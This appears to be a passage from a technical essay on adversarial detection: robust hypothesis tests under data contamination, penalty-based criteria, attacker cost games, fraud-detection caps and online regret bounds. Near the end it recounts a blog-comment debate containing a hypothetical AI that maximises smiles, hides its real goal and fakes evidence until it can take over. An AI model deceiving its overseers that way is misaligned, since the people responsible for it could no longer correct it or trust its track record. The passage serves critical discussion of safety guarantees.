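Errors smaller than halving the level can also make this detector break down. At ε = 0.0001, it breaks down once the defender's guess is more than about 27% too low. At ε = 0.000001, a guess 6% too low is enough. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that the relative error needed for a breakdown shrinks to zero as ε does, and that the same kind of breakdown occurs under additive contamination.

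The tests in both examples are designed to extract as much evidence as possible from symbol 3. A cruder test counts the records showing a 2 or a 3 and flags the data if their share exceeds 50.05%. Without contamination, that share is 50% in normal data and 50.1% under attack. Contamination at level 0.0001 can move each figure by at most 0.01 percentage points, so the threshold stays between them.

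At a level of 0.0001, this crude test needs about 4.2 million observations for an error sum of 10%, which is close to the best possible. If the level is 10% higher, the error sum rises only to about 11%, and with more data the test keeps working at any level below 0.0005. On clean data, however, it needs several hundred times as many observations as a test that uses symbol 3. A defender who doubts the guessed level and can collect enough data has a good reason to use this test.

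### When a wrong guess does little harm

The crude test is an instance of Scheffé's test, which counts the outcomes that are more probable under one hypothesis than the other. Vallinayagam and colleagues use it to limit how much the required sample size can jump when the contamination level changes. If d is the total variation distance between the modelled distributions, and the contamination level is at most d/4, the required sample size is between order 1/d and order 1/d². Changing the contamination level within that limit therefore at most squares the sample size, up to a constant factor.

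When contamination is very low, below about two-ninths of H², the defender needs at most a constant multiple of the data needed with no contamination. In the example, this covers levels up to about 0.000022, where the figure in the table's last column would be roughly 13,000 instead of 5,000. A defender who is confident that the level is in this range doesn't need to know it more precisely.

Outside this range, changes of order ε² in the level alter the required sample size by at most a constant factor. This is mathematically reassuring but of little use to a defender, who at ε = 0.0001 would have to know the level to about one part in 10,000. For additive and total variation contamination, the jumps in the example occur only when the level changes by more than about ε^(3/2), which is 1% of the level here. Vallinayagam and colleagues leave open what happens for changes between these two sizes.

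The defender may also be unsure which kind of contamination to expect. In the example, additive contamination at a level of 0.0001 requires about 56,000 observations in the units of the table, compared with 1.56 million for total variation contamination. The additive adversary needs almost exactly twice the level to cancel symbol 3, and the two kinds of contamination then require the same number of observations. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that in general, for levels ε up to d/4, total variation contamination at ε never requires more data than additive contamination at 2ε, up to a constant factor.

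They find much the same for subtractive contamination, in which the adversary suppresses records and so can't raise any outcome's probability by a factor of more than 1 + ε. This result requires a level very slightly above 2ε. Seeing the whole data set before altering it helps an adversary even less, about as much as an arbitrarily small percentage increase in the level.

These comparisons mean that the choice between the models matters less than the choice of level, but it can still do harm because doubling the level can itself cause a polynomial jump.

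### Can the data reveal the level?

When contamination is additive, its level cannot in general be estimated from the data. The contaminating distribution can be anything, including an exact copy of the model, so data that fit the model perfectly are consistent with no contamination, with 5% or with 50%. Data that fit badly can provide a lower bound on the level, but not an upper bound.

Contamination that copies the model is harmless, but the same data may also come from a different distribution plus contamination that hides the difference. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, work out how this ambiguity affects confidence intervals for the centre of a distribution, θ. A confidence interval is a range computed from the data that contains θ with at least a stated probability, such as 95%. They ask how short the interval can be if it has to be valid for every contamination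 level up to 5%.

The clearest case is the Laplace distribution, whose density falls off as e^(−|x−θ|) on both sides of its centre. If 95% of the data come from a Laplace distribution centred at 0.05, the other 5% can be chosen so that the mixture is exactly a clean Laplace distribution centred at 0. No amount of data can distinguish the contaminated distribution from the clean one, so every valid interval has to allow for both centres. Even with unlimited clean data, someone who doesn't know the data are clean cannot locate the centre more precisely than this.

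The trick works because moving a Laplace distribution by 0.05 changes its density by at most about 5% anywhere. In a Gaussian, the ratio between the original density and the shifted one keeps growing towards the tails. Additive contamination can add records in the tail, but it can remove only 5% of those already there. If the tail on one side holds far fewer observations than a proposed centre implies, the defender can reject that centre whatever the contamination.

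With n observations, the defender can look about √(2 log n) standard deviations into the tail before the data run out. At that distance, a shift of the centre by r changes the density by a factor of roughly e^(r√(2 log n)), which stands out only if r is at least of order 1/√(log n). This is why the shortest adaptive interval for a Gaussian centre has a length of order

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)),

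whereas a defender who knows ε can achieve 1/√n + ε. On clean data, halving the interval takes four times as many observations if the defender knows the data are clean. Otherwise it takes roughly the fourth power of the original number, so 10,000 observations would have to become 10¹⁶.

Luo and Gao construct an interval that achieves the best possible rate, but its practical value is limited. For 10,000 clean observations with a standard deviation of 1, their 95% interval is about 1.2 wide. A defender who assumes 5% contamination and puts a margin around the sample median gets an interval about 0.33 wide, which is also valid at every lower contamination level. The adaptive interval shrinks as n grows, while the median-based one never falls below about 0.26, but the adaptive interval would become narrower only at sample sizes too large to ever collect.

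The sample median doesn't depend on the contamination level, and its error is of the best possible order at every level. The defender can therefore have a good estimate without being able to tell how good it is. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) finds the same gap with a weaker adversary, who can shift the means of some observations but cannot control their random noise. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) finds it for measurements with many components. In that setting, the best adaptive method is also too slow to compute, and the paper gives evidence that no fast method can match it.

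Luo and Gao prove that finding such intervals is equivalent to solving a family of detection problems. In each problem, the defender must distinguish a distribution with up to 5% contamination from a slightly shifted one whose contamination level may be much lower. The limits on the intervals are therefore also limits on detectors. In *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, Cho, Luo and Gao (2025) extend the approach to a single rate, such as the share of odd records in a stream, and measure exactly how much worse the intervals become when the contamination level is unknown. They also prove that adapting to an unknown level is impossible in a related model of random networks.

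The outlook is worst under total variation contamination, the kind a defender should fear most. The adversary can remove observations from the tail as well as add them, which defeats the method that works for Gaussian data. A Gaussian distribution centred at 0 is within 5% total variation distance of one centred at 0.125, so clean data from the first could be altered data from the second, and no adaptive interval can shrink below a fixed length.

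A small upper limit on the level, obtained from outside the data, helps a great deal. If the defender knows that the level is at most 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 observations, not knowing its exact value weakens the guarantee by at most a constant factor. The defender might get such a limit by tracing a random sample of records back to their origin, or from knowing how many accounts an attacker could control.

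### A penalty instead of a boundary

A guarantee that assumes a contamination level of 5% fully covers an adversary who alters 4.9% of the data and does not cover one who alters 5.1%, although nobody believes in such a sharp boundary. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a criterion without a cutoff, known as multiplier preferences. It considers every possible distribution but makes each one count for less the further it is from the model.

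Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, set out this approach alongside the usual one. Let Q be the model's distribution for the whole data set, P a possible true distribution, and L the loss from using a particular detector. The usual criterion is the largest average loss over a fixed set of distributions P. The multiplier criterion is

V = max over all P of { average loss under P − λ·D(P‖Q) },

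where D is relative entropy and λ is a positive number. The criterion applies this calculation to each hypothesis, normal and attack, and takes the larger result. A large λ makes departures from the model expensive, so V is close to the average loss the model predicts. A small λ makes them cheap, so V is close to the worst loss that could ever occur.

The maximum looks hard to compute, since P can be any distribution at all, but it has a simple formula:

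V = λ log( average of e^(L/λ) under Q ).

The defender can therefore treat the model as exactly right and exaggerate the large losses. Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 5 for a miss. Under the model, one detector has a 20% false-alarm rate and a 4% miss rate, and a more sensitive one has rates of 35% and 1%. The table gives V for each detector.

| | Full trust in the model | λ = 10 | λ = 1 |
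|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive detector | 0.20 | 0.26 | 1.93 |
| More sensitive detector | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

A defender who trusts the model should choose the less sensitive detector. At λ = 1, the more sensitive one is better, because a modest departure from the model could make serious misses much more common.

The definition of V implies that the average loss under any distribution P is at most V + λ·D(P‖Q). This holds for every λ, so a poorly chosen λ makes the bound weak but not false. The bound applies however far P is from Q, as long as D(P‖Q) is finite. But the defender doesn't know D(P‖Q), the distance between the model and the truth, and so doesn't know the bound's value. With a hard boundary, the defender is instead unsure whether the theorem's condition holds.

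The penalty may change the bound without changing the choice of detector. If every error carries the same loss and the detectors do not randomise, V rises with the larger of the two error rates, so λ never affects how the detectors rank. With unequal losses, λ moves the detector's threshold, but the best detector still uses the ordinary, unclipped likelihood ratio. Andrews and colleagues similarly find that, for estimation with squared-error loss, large samples and no further restrictions, the best estimator is maximum likelihood, the standard method for someone who fully trusts the model.

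Relative entropy is also a poor measure of some adversaries. It is infinite whenever P allows an outcome that Q rules out. In the three-symbol example, even a single planted 3 is impossible under the model of normal data, so the bound gives no guarantee against the contamination that misled the detector. Giving symbol 3 a probability of one in a million in the model makes the relative entropy finite, but relative entropy adds up over independent observations. Planting 3s at a rate of 0.0001 for 100,000 observations brings it to about 36. With a loss of 1 per error, the bound is then informative only if λ is below about 0.03, so a value of λ that seems reasonable for a short run can be useless for a long one.

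Andrews and colleagues combine the two approaches in what they call constrained multiplier preferences. The researcher imposes hard constraints on the parts of the model that seem reliable and uses the penalty for the rest. In their example, two teams run an experiment, and the researcher trusts the first team to have followed the protocol but has doubts about the second. A defender could do the same with two logs, one of which the adversary cannot write to. That log would have to fit the model of normal data, while the other could depart from it, subject to the penalty.

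Andrews and colleagues also identify the axioms that lead to each criterion. For example, multiplier preferences follow from several conditions that include the sure-thing principle, under which, if two procedures behave identically on some of the possible data, the choice between them should depend only on how they behave on the rest. A defender who accepts the axioms has a reason to use relative entropy rather than another distance, but still has to choose the value of λ, the model at the centre, the losses and the list of trusted parts by judgement.

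One axiom makes λ the same for every value of the unknown parameter, which in detection means the same for normal data as for attacks. A defender who trusts the model of normal data more than the model of attacks would have to drop this axiom and choose two values of λ, much like the two contamination levels in Gül's extension of Huber's test.

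## What if the adversary's goals are unknown?

The 35% bound for the 3/8 mixture of two detectors holds whatever the adversary wants, as long as its only options are attacks A and B. Many models include the adversary's goals and costs in order to improve on such bounds. Solving these models means finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing its own strategy alone. The miss rate predicted at equilibrium can be far below the minimax bound, but the prediction is only as accurate as the description of the adversary.

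This approach to spam filtering goes back to *Adversarial Classification*, a 2004 paper by Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, note that the 2004 paper covered only one simple type of filter (naive Bayes) and a single round of best responses. Later researchers have looked for strategies that remain stable after any number of rounds.

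### What a cost estimate is worth

A defender who is sure that the adversary will use attack A picks detector 1 and expects to miss 10% of attacks, but misses 60% if the adversary uses attack B instead.

The defender might instead believe only that B costs the adversary more than A. The table gives this extra cost in units where getting one attack past the detector is worth 1 to the adversary. Its values are for the case where both sides choose at the same time.

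| Extra cost of B | Share of inputs sent to detector 1 | Misses predicted at equilibrium | Misses if the adversary always uses A | Misses if it always uses B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 62.5% | 35% | 25% | 45% |
| 0.4 | 87.5% | 35% | 15% | 55% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 10% | 10% | 60% |

In the second and third rows, the defender adjusts its strategy for the cost, but the predicted miss rate is still 35%. A defender is willing to use both detectors only if they miss equally often. This happens when the adversary splits its attacks evenly between A and B, and each detector then misses 35%. The equilibrium strategy is therefore predicted to miss no fewer attacks than the minimax mixture, and it does worse if the adversary favours B. The cost estimate helps only when it is above 0.5, where B is no longer worth using.

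A defender who commits first and lets the adversary see the probabilities can do better. Suppose B costs the adversary 0.2 more than A, and the defender sends 62% of inputs to detector 1. B then gets through 44.8% of the time and A 25.2%. The difference of 0.196 is slightly less than B's extra cost, so the adversary prefers A and the miss rate is about 25%. But if B's true extra cost is 0.19, the adversary switches to B and the miss rate rises to almost 45%.

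Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that this kind of fragility is widespread. They study a designer who can choose a classifier only once, when people can change their data to get a better decision, at some cost to themselves. For a broad class of cost functions, even a small error in the estimated cost can reduce the classifier to trivial accuracy in the worst case. They propose choosing the classifier with the best worst-case performance across a set of plausible cost functions.

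In the two-detector game, a defender who knows only that B costs the adversary between 0.1 and 0.3 more than A should plan for 0.1 and send just under half of the inputs to detector 1. The adversary then prefers A throughout that range, and the miss rate is about 30%. A defender who knew the difference was 0.2 could reduce the miss rate to 25%, while one who knew nothing about the costs could only reduce it to 35%.

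### An attacker who prefers the cheapest attack

The games in Yasodharan and Loiseau apply the same idea to a detector that bases its decision on many observations. Normal data follow a fixed distribution p, and the attacker picks one distribution q from a class Q for all n independent observations. The attacker's payoff is the probability of getting past the detector minus a cost c(q). The defender minimises a weighted sum of false alarms and misses in one version and follows the Neyman–Pearson approach in the other. These games are not zero-sum, because the attacker's costs do not benefit the defender.

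Their main result is that, as n grows, the error at equilibrium shrinks as fast as it would if the attacker always used q\*, the distribution that minimizes the attacker's cost function. In the Neyman–Pearson version, the miss rate therefore has the exponent D(p‖q\*), which Stein's lemma gives for that attack. The minimax exponent instead depends on the attack that is hardest to detect, whatever its value under the cost function.

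Consider again the monitor that sorts records into ordinary and odd. Suppose 10% of normal records are odd, and an attacker can choose any rate between 25% and 50%. A rate of 40% is cheapest because it is what the fraud produces when the attacker makes no effort to hide. The equilibrium exponent is 0.226 per record. The exponent for the hardest attack, at 25%, is 0.072. Over 50 records, these exponents alone suggest miss rates that differ by a factor of about 2,200. Exact calculation with a 5% false-alarm rate gives a smaller but still very large difference:

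| Records | Misses if the attacker uses the cheapest rate, 40% | Misses if the attacker uses 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.035% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 0.000004% | 0.9% |

The attacker returns to the lowest-cost rate because hiding hardly helps once the detector has enough data. With 50 records, moving from 40% to 25% raises the chance of success by almost 11 percentage points, so an attacker who values success at 1 will move if the added cost is less than about 0.11. With 100 records, the added cost must be less than about 0.01. Any fixed difference in cost eventually outweighs the benefit of hiding, but the theorem does not give the number of records required.

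In a simulation by Yasodharan and Loiseau, normal users produce 1s half the time, and the attacker can choose any rate from 70% to 90% but would prefer 80% if detection didn't matter. With 200 observations, the best cut-off against an 80% rate is 133 ones, but the attacker's best response to that cut-off is to switch to 70%, so the pair of strategies is not stable. With 250 observations, the attacker's best response to the cut-off designed for 80% is to stay at 80%, so the pair is stable.

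The model also leaves out the option of not attacking. In reality, an attacker with a 0.000004% chance of success would give up or look for a method outside the class, and the prediction does not cover such methods.

### The conditions behind the prediction

The theorem assumes that Q is closed and does not contain p, and that every outcome has positive probability under p and under every attack. The cost function must be continuous, and exactly one attack must minimize it. The requirement of a single minimizing attack excludes the ordinary minimax problem, in which every attack has zero cost. If several attacks minimize the cost, Yasodharan and Loiseau show only that the attacker ends up near one or more of them.

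The last condition is more restrictive. Every attack in Q has to be closer in relative entropy to the cheapest attack than to normal data. In the monitor example, every attack must therefore produce more than about 23% odd records, so a class that starts at 25% just qualifies.

Yasodharan and Loiseau give an example where this condition fails, in the version of the game with a weighted sum of errors. Normal users again produce 1s half the time, and the attacker can choose any rate from 60% to 90%. The attacker incurs no penalty at 90%, and the penalty for any other rate is three times its distance from 90%. A detector designed for 90% accepts the data as normal when fewer than about 73% of the symbols are 1s. An attacker who moves to 70% incurs a penalty of 0.6 and, with enough data, evades detection almost every time, so the attacker does not stay at 90% and the defender has to plan for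 lower rates as well. The error exponent at equilibrium is about 0.032, whereas the formula for the attack with the lowest penalty gives 0.111. The penalty still helps the defender, because the exponent against a rate of 60% would be only about 0.005.

With only two outcomes, as in the monitor example, a mistake about costs in the Neyman–Pearson version changes the predicted miss rate but not the detector. Yasodharan and Loiseau prove that a single test, which flags the data when there are too many odd records, is best against every attack in the class. A defender who expects a miss rate of 0.035% should therefore use the same cut-off as one who prepares for 10.9%.

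With three outcomes, the defender can also choose the wrong detector. Suppose there are two types of odd record:

| | Ordinary | Odd, type 1 | Odd, type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Cheapest attack | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Another attack | 70% | 2% | 28% |

The likelihood ratio test for the attacker's easiest attack gives type 2 records no weight, because they are equally common in normal data and in that attack. The other attack produces so few type 1 records that it scores as less suspicious than normal data. With more observations, the test misses it almost every time, although counting type 2 records would reveal it. The closeness condition excludes this attack from Q. When the condition holds, the equilibrium detector's miss rate tends to zero against every attack in the class, including those the attacker was not expected to use.

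There is also a bound for any number of observations. In their proof, Yasodharan and Loiseau use the fact that the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game in which the attacker's cost is subtracted from the detector's error. In the Neyman–Pearson version, the equilibrium detector therefore minimises the largest value of the miss rate minus the cost. If that value is V, then for every attack in Q,

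miss rate ≤ V + c(q).

The inequality holds whatever the attacker's real costs are, because c(q) is now only the number the defender used in the calculation. In the two-detector table, with an assumed extra cost of 0.2, V is 25% and the miss rate against B is 25% + 20% = 45%. Assigning a high cost to an attack therefore weakens the guarantee against it. The bound has the same form as the one from multiplier preferences, with the cost of the attack in place of the relative-entropy penalty.

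According to *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game*, Zhang and Zou extended the nonzero-sum game to detectors that can stop collecting data early. Their method starts with a guess at the adversary's strategy and then designs a test for it. The paper's own zero-sum game needs no such guess, but it assumes that the adversary aims only to slow detection.

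### An attacker with one of several goals

A defender may know which goals are possible but not which one a particular attacker has. Roussillon and Loiseau model this as a Bayesian game, in which a player knows only the probabilities of the opponent's possible types. Each type of attacker gains g(v) if an input v gets through and loses l(v) if the detector catches it. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains and also incurs a loss for false alarms.

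The defender's strategy is fully described by π(v), the probability of flagging each input v. To keep a given type's average gain at or below a cap G, the defender needs

(1 − π(v))·g(v) − π(v)·l(v) ≤ G

for every v, which means that π(v) must be at least (g(v) − G)/(g(v) + l(v)). With several types, the defender calculates this minimum for each one and uses the largest, or zero if they are all negative. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the best strategy always has this form, so the defender only has to choose one cap per type. Lower caps reduce losses from attacks but cause more false alarms. To carry out the strategy, the defender draws a threshold at random between 0 and 1 for each input and flags the input if π(v) is at least that high.

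They apply the method to 284,807 card payments, with a single type of attacker who gains the amount of the payment if it goes through and loses nothing if caught. For payments above G, the formula becomes π = 1 − G/amount. When blocking an honest payment costs the bank 0.6% of its amount, the best strategy flags a €700 payment about 90% of the time, giving a cap G of about €70. When blocking one costs 7.4%, the best strategy flags the same €700 payment only about 10% of the time, and the cap is about €630.

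The probabilities of the different types affect only the choice of caps. Once set, each cap holds whatever those probabilities really are. It also holds whatever the attacker's motive, provided that g and l correctly describe the defender's losses. An attacker who wants to embarrass the bank rather than make money still can't cost it more than €70 per attempt on average.

Losses are not capped for an attacker whose effect on the defender is missing from the list. Suppose a criminal makes €1 purchases to find out which stolen card numbers work, and each successful test later costs the bank €200. A strategy that caps losses from ordinary fraud at €70 never flags a €1 purchase, so the bank loses €200 every time.

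Adding card testers to the list solves this problem, but capping the loss from testers at €70 would require the bank to flag 65% of small purchases. If the bank believes that testers make up only 5% of attackers, it might settle for a cap of €180 and flag only 10%. Its average loss per attack is then at most 0.95 × €70 + 0.05 × €180, or €75.50. If half of the attackers are testers, the limit rises to €125. A wrong prior can make the average loss larger than expected, but the loss cannot exceed the highest cap.

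Attackers benefit when the defender thinks their type is rare. In a simulation with two types of attacker that prefer opposite kinds of attack, Roussillon and Loiseau lower the probability of one type from 50% to 5%. The defender then has less reason to guard against that type's attacks, so that type can use more profitable ones, while the other type must use less profitable ones.

The defender can also learn the caps from labelled examples of past attacks and normal data, without knowing the probabilities of the types in advance. In simulated games with four types and more than 500,000 possible inputs, 100 examples were enough to get close to the best strategy. But the defender still has to know the gains and losses for each type, and past data contain no information about a type that has not yet appeared.

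### When randomising helps

The adversary's goal can also determine whether the defender should randomise. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) consider a defender with two classifiers and an adversary who has learned how the classifiers behave by watching their decisions. They prove that if the defender could learn a classifier efficiently from data, the adversary can efficiently learn to imitate it. The imitation is less accurate when the defender switches between two classifiers at random.

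In a targeted attack, such as a phishing email written for one person, the adversary looks for an input that one of the defender's two classifiers misses. The attack succeeds if the defender uses that classifier, or if the other one misses the input too. Let Δ be the share of inputs on which the two disagree, and p the probability that the defender uses classifier 1. The adversary's chance of success is 1 − Δ + pΔ when it targets classifier 1 and 1 − pΔ when it targets classifier 2. The larger of these is smallest at p = ½, where both equal 1 − Δ/2, so the defender should use each classifier half the time, even if one is more accurate.

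The benefit may be small, because two accurate classifiers must agree on most inputs. Δ cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, so if each is wrong 2% of the time, a targeted attack still succeeds at least 98% of the time. As with attack C, an input that both classifiers miss gets through however they are mixed.

In an indiscriminate attack, such as bulk spam, the adversary affects a broad range of inputs and can't aim at the ones a given classifier gets wrong. In the simplest version of the model, if the adversary attacks whichever classifier lets it cause the most errors, the defender should always use the more accurate one. If the adversary instead attacks whichever classifier the defender uses more often, randomising between the two can help by drawing the attack towards the one that is harder to disrupt. Vorobeychik and Li expect this to be uncommon, because the two classifiers will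 usually be about equally easy to disrupt.

Suppose the classifiers have error rates of 10% and 5% and disagree on 12% of inputs. Using each half the time reduces the success rate of a targeted attack from 100% to 94%. Against an indiscriminate attack that causes errors on 10% of inputs, using both raises the overall error rate from 14.5% to about 16.8%. A defender who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect has to weigh the harm from one successful targeted attack against the harm from many ordinary errors.

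## What can be guaranteed without a model of the adversary?

A defender who can't say which attacks are possible, or what the adversary wants, can still get some guarantees. But the defender has to accept a guarantee that is only relative to a fixed set of rules, rely on attacks being measurably different from normal data, or let the detector refuse to classify some inputs.

### Doing almost as well as the best rule

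Suppose a defender has 1,000 detection rules and doesn't know which to trust. Records arrive one at a time. The defender flags or passes each one and then learns whether it was an attack. The defender wants to keep regret small, which here means the number of mistakes the defender makes minus the number made by the best rule in hindsight.

The exponential-weights algorithm achieves this. Every rule starts with a weight of 1. For each record, the defender picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows it. After learning the truth, the defender multiplies the weight of every rule that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number. With N rules and T rounds, setting η to √(8 ln N / T) keeps the expected regret below

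√((T ln N)/2),

whatever records the adversary sends. For 1,000 rules and 10,000 rounds, η is 0.074, so each mistake costs a rule about 7% of its weight. The bound is about 186 extra mistakes, which is under 2% of the rounds.

The proof follows the total weight of all the rules. If the best rule makes L mistakes, the total at the end is at least that rule's own weight, e^(−ηL). If the defender has a probability m of being wrong on some round, then a share m of the weight is on rules that are wrong, and the total shrinks to 1 − m + me^(−η) of its previous value. This factor is at most e^(−ηm + η²/8). Multiplying these factors over all the rounds and writing M for the expected number of mistakes, the final total is at most N·e^(−ηM + η²T/8). Combining the two limits gives

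M − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term accounts for not knowing at the start which rule is best, and the second for reacting to each round's result. With the chosen η, each comes to 93 mistakes. The bound depends on N only through its logarithm, so a million rules would raise it to just 263.

The adversary may know the weights and every earlier choice, but it must not know the next random draw, as with the 3/8 mixture. The defender must also learn after every round whether there was an attack. If nobody notices a successful attack, the defender records it as a correct pass, and the rules that missed it gain weight relative to the rules that flagged it.

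The more serious limitation is that the guarantee is only relative to the best rule. If 3,000 of the 10,000 records belong to a new attack that all 1,000 rules miss, a detector that also misses all 3,000 satisfies the bound. Even if one rule is perfect, a detector could miss every attack when attacks are rare. With 100 attacks among the 10,000 records, missing them all would still leave it within 186 mistakes of the perfect rule. Counting a miss as 100 times worse than a false alarm doesn't help, because the bound grows in proportion to the largest loss.

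A defender who can assume that one of the rules is perfect can do much better by following the majority of the rules that have never been wrong. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of those rules, so a defender who starts with 1,000 rules makes at most nine mistakes, however long the run.

### Infinitely many rules

Neither bound applies directly when the set of rules is infinite. For example, a detector might give each record a score between 0 and 1 and flag it if the score is at or above some threshold. Any number between 0 and 1 could be the right threshold, and the defender has to learn it from experience.

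The defender is unsure only about scores between the highest known normal record and the lowest known attack. The record on round t can fall in that gap only if it is the closest so far to the threshold on its side. If the scores are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the probability of this is at most 2/t, so the defender should expect fewer than 20 doubtful records over 10,000 rounds.

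An adversary that chooses the scores can make a detector wrong on every round, even though some threshold fits all the records perfectly. It first sends a record with a score of 0.5. If the detector passes the record, the record turns out to be an attack, so the threshold is at most 0.5 and the adversary sends 0.25 next. If the detector flags the record, the record turns out to be normal and the adversary sends 0.75. The adversary keeps choosing the middle of the remaining gap, so earlier records never settle whether the next one is an attack. Even a detector that guesses at random is wrong at least half the time.

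Two measures of a class of rules capture this difference. The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold flags a score and passes a higher one. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on any detector that doesn't randomise, while leaving at least one rule in the class that fits all the data. For thresholds it is infinite. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) explains that a finite VC dimension is enough for learning from independent data, whereas learning from adversarial data requires a finite Littlestone dimension.

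This result is less severe in practice because real scores have finite precision, which limits the number of mistakes an adversary can force. If the detector rounds scores to three decimal places, there are about 1,000 possible thresholds, and the majority method makes at most nine mistakes. With 32-bit scores, it makes at most 32.

### An adversary who reacts to the detector

Regret compares the performance of the defender's choices with that of a fixed rule on the records that arrived. But an adversary that reacts to the defender might have sent different records if the defender had used the fixed rule all along.

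Suppose a defender can use a strict or a lax setting each day. If yesterday's setting was strict, attackers stay away today, and today's loss is 0.2 for strict and 0.1 for lax. If yesterday's setting was lax, many attack today, and the loss is 0.6 for strict and 0.5 for lax. Lax is better by 0.1 on any day, so exponential weights soon settles on it and loses about 0.5 a day. Its regret is close to zero, since a strict setting would have done worse on each of those days. But a defender who was always strict would have lost only 0.2 a day.

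Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed a different measure in a 2012 paper, *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. Policy regret compares the defender's loss with the loss it would have had if it had used one rule from the start and the adversary had reacted to that. Let ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the loss on round t after the choices a₁ to aₜ. Policy regret is then

Σ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) − min over a of Σ ℓₜ(a, …, a).

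Ordinary regret uses the defender's real choices a₁ to aₜ₋₁ in the second sum and replaces only aₜ. In the example, ordinary regret after 10,000 days is about zero and policy regret is about 3,000.

No algorithm can keep policy regret small against every adversary. An attacker might decide from the detector's first action whether to attack on every later day, and the defender cannot undo that action. Arora, Dekel and Tewari get a useful bound by assuming that the adversary remembers only a fixed number of recent rounds. The defender then keeps each choice for a long block of rounds, so that the adversary's reaction to the previous choice affects only the start of the block. In their setting, the defender sees only the loss of the rule it is using, and the bound grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T. The defender has to use a rule for a whole block to learn how the adversary responds to it, so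 comparing 1,000 rules takes many rounds. The memory limit is also an assumption about the adversary, of a kind that ordinary regret bounds don't need.

### Does a regret bound remove the need to trust a model?

Steinhardt (2014), in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, used regret bounds to answer the common charge that frequentist methods, which do without prior probabilities, work only if the model is correct or the data are independent draws from one distribution. Steinhardt's example is a gambler who sees other people's bets before placing his own. After a fairly small number of races, he can do almost as well as the best of these bettors, even if there are a billion of them and their results are correlated in complicated ways. By the formula above, the bound for a billion bettors and 10,000 races is 322 extra mistakes. Steinhardt says this is possible because the method measures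 error relative to the best predictor in the set.

In the comments, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how such an algorithm would handle a change of context. He imagined an AI whose goal is to maximise smiles. While it is weak, it gets smiles by making people happy. Once it is intelligent enough, it hides its real goal and fakes the evidence, and when it has the technology, it fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. Yudkowsky had first used this example to argue against frequentist-style guarantees based on an AI's past good behaviour.

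Steinhardt thought this a poor test, because judging any method by it takes a lot of guesswork. He also argued that an agent with nearly human intelligence would cope with changes of context. Another commenter replied that such changes constantly cause humans to make mistakes. Steinhardt still sketched an answer, which was to let the learner ask its programmers for a small fixed penalty, such as 0.001. The learner would ask while it was uncertain and act alone later. Yudkowsky's rough proposal was similar, a Bayesian AI that asks its programmers about ambiguities in its goals.

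The regret theorem still holds in this example, but a bound of 186 mistakes in 10,000 rounds is worthless if a single mistake is fatal. Asking for help works only if the learner can tell when to ask. If all 1,000 rules judge the faked evidence to be genuine, the learner has no reason to ask. A Bayesian learner has the same problem if its prior gives almost no weight to the possibility of deception. Steinhardt acknowledged that some assumption is unavoidable, because for any program that might describe the world, a slightly longer one behaves identically until the present decision and then punishes that decision severely. Bayesians give the longer program a low prior probability, but in his view this does not solve the problem.

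Another objection is that regret bounds belong to game theory, not statistics. On this view, a regret bound can't count as a success for either Bayesians or frequentists, because it involves no probability distribution for the data and no unknown parameter to estimate. A commenter similarly complained that the essay labelled every method that isn't obviously Bayesian as frequentist, though Steinhardt had said in it that he was using the word this broadly for simplicity. The boundary between game theory and statistics was never sharp, since Wald treated statistical decisions as a game against Nature. But the objection does raise a distinction that is useful to a defender, between an opponent and a world that merely changes. Customers whose habits drift aren't trying to defeat the detector, so a method that models the drift may do much better than the worst-case bound.

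### Knowing only what normal data look like

Regret bounds require feedback about attacks, but a bank that installs a voice-recognition system may have thousands of recordings of the account holder and none of an impostor. Training a detector on normal data alone is called single-class classification. El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, analyse it as a zero-sum game and assume that the defender knows the normal distribution P exactly. The defender chooses a probability of flagging each possible input, keeping the false-alarm rate at or below δ, and the adversary then chooses the attack distribution Q.

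If Q is unrestricted, the defender can guarantee very little. The average probability of flagging normal data is at most δ, so at least one normal input is flagged with probability δ or less, and the adversary can send that input every time. The defender's best response is to flag every normal-looking input with the same probability δ, which gives a miss rate of 1 − δ, compared with 100% for a detector that doesn't randomise.

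Most practical methods flag the rarest kinds of input. El-Yaniv and Nisenson point out that this can be exactly the wrong strategy against an intruder who has watched legitimate users and copies what they do most often. But they also prove that it is the best non-random strategy if the adversary has enough freedom. This means, roughly, that an adversary who can favour a common input over a rarer one can also shift its attacks towards the rarer one, and that it can swap equally common inputs.

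One way to get a useful guarantee is to require the attack distribution Q to differ from the normal distribution P by a minimum amount, D(Q‖P) ≥ Λ, where D is relative entropy. The order of P and Q matters because D(P‖Q) becomes enormous if the adversary merely avoids something that normal users occasionally do, so a minimum on it would hardly restrict the adversary.

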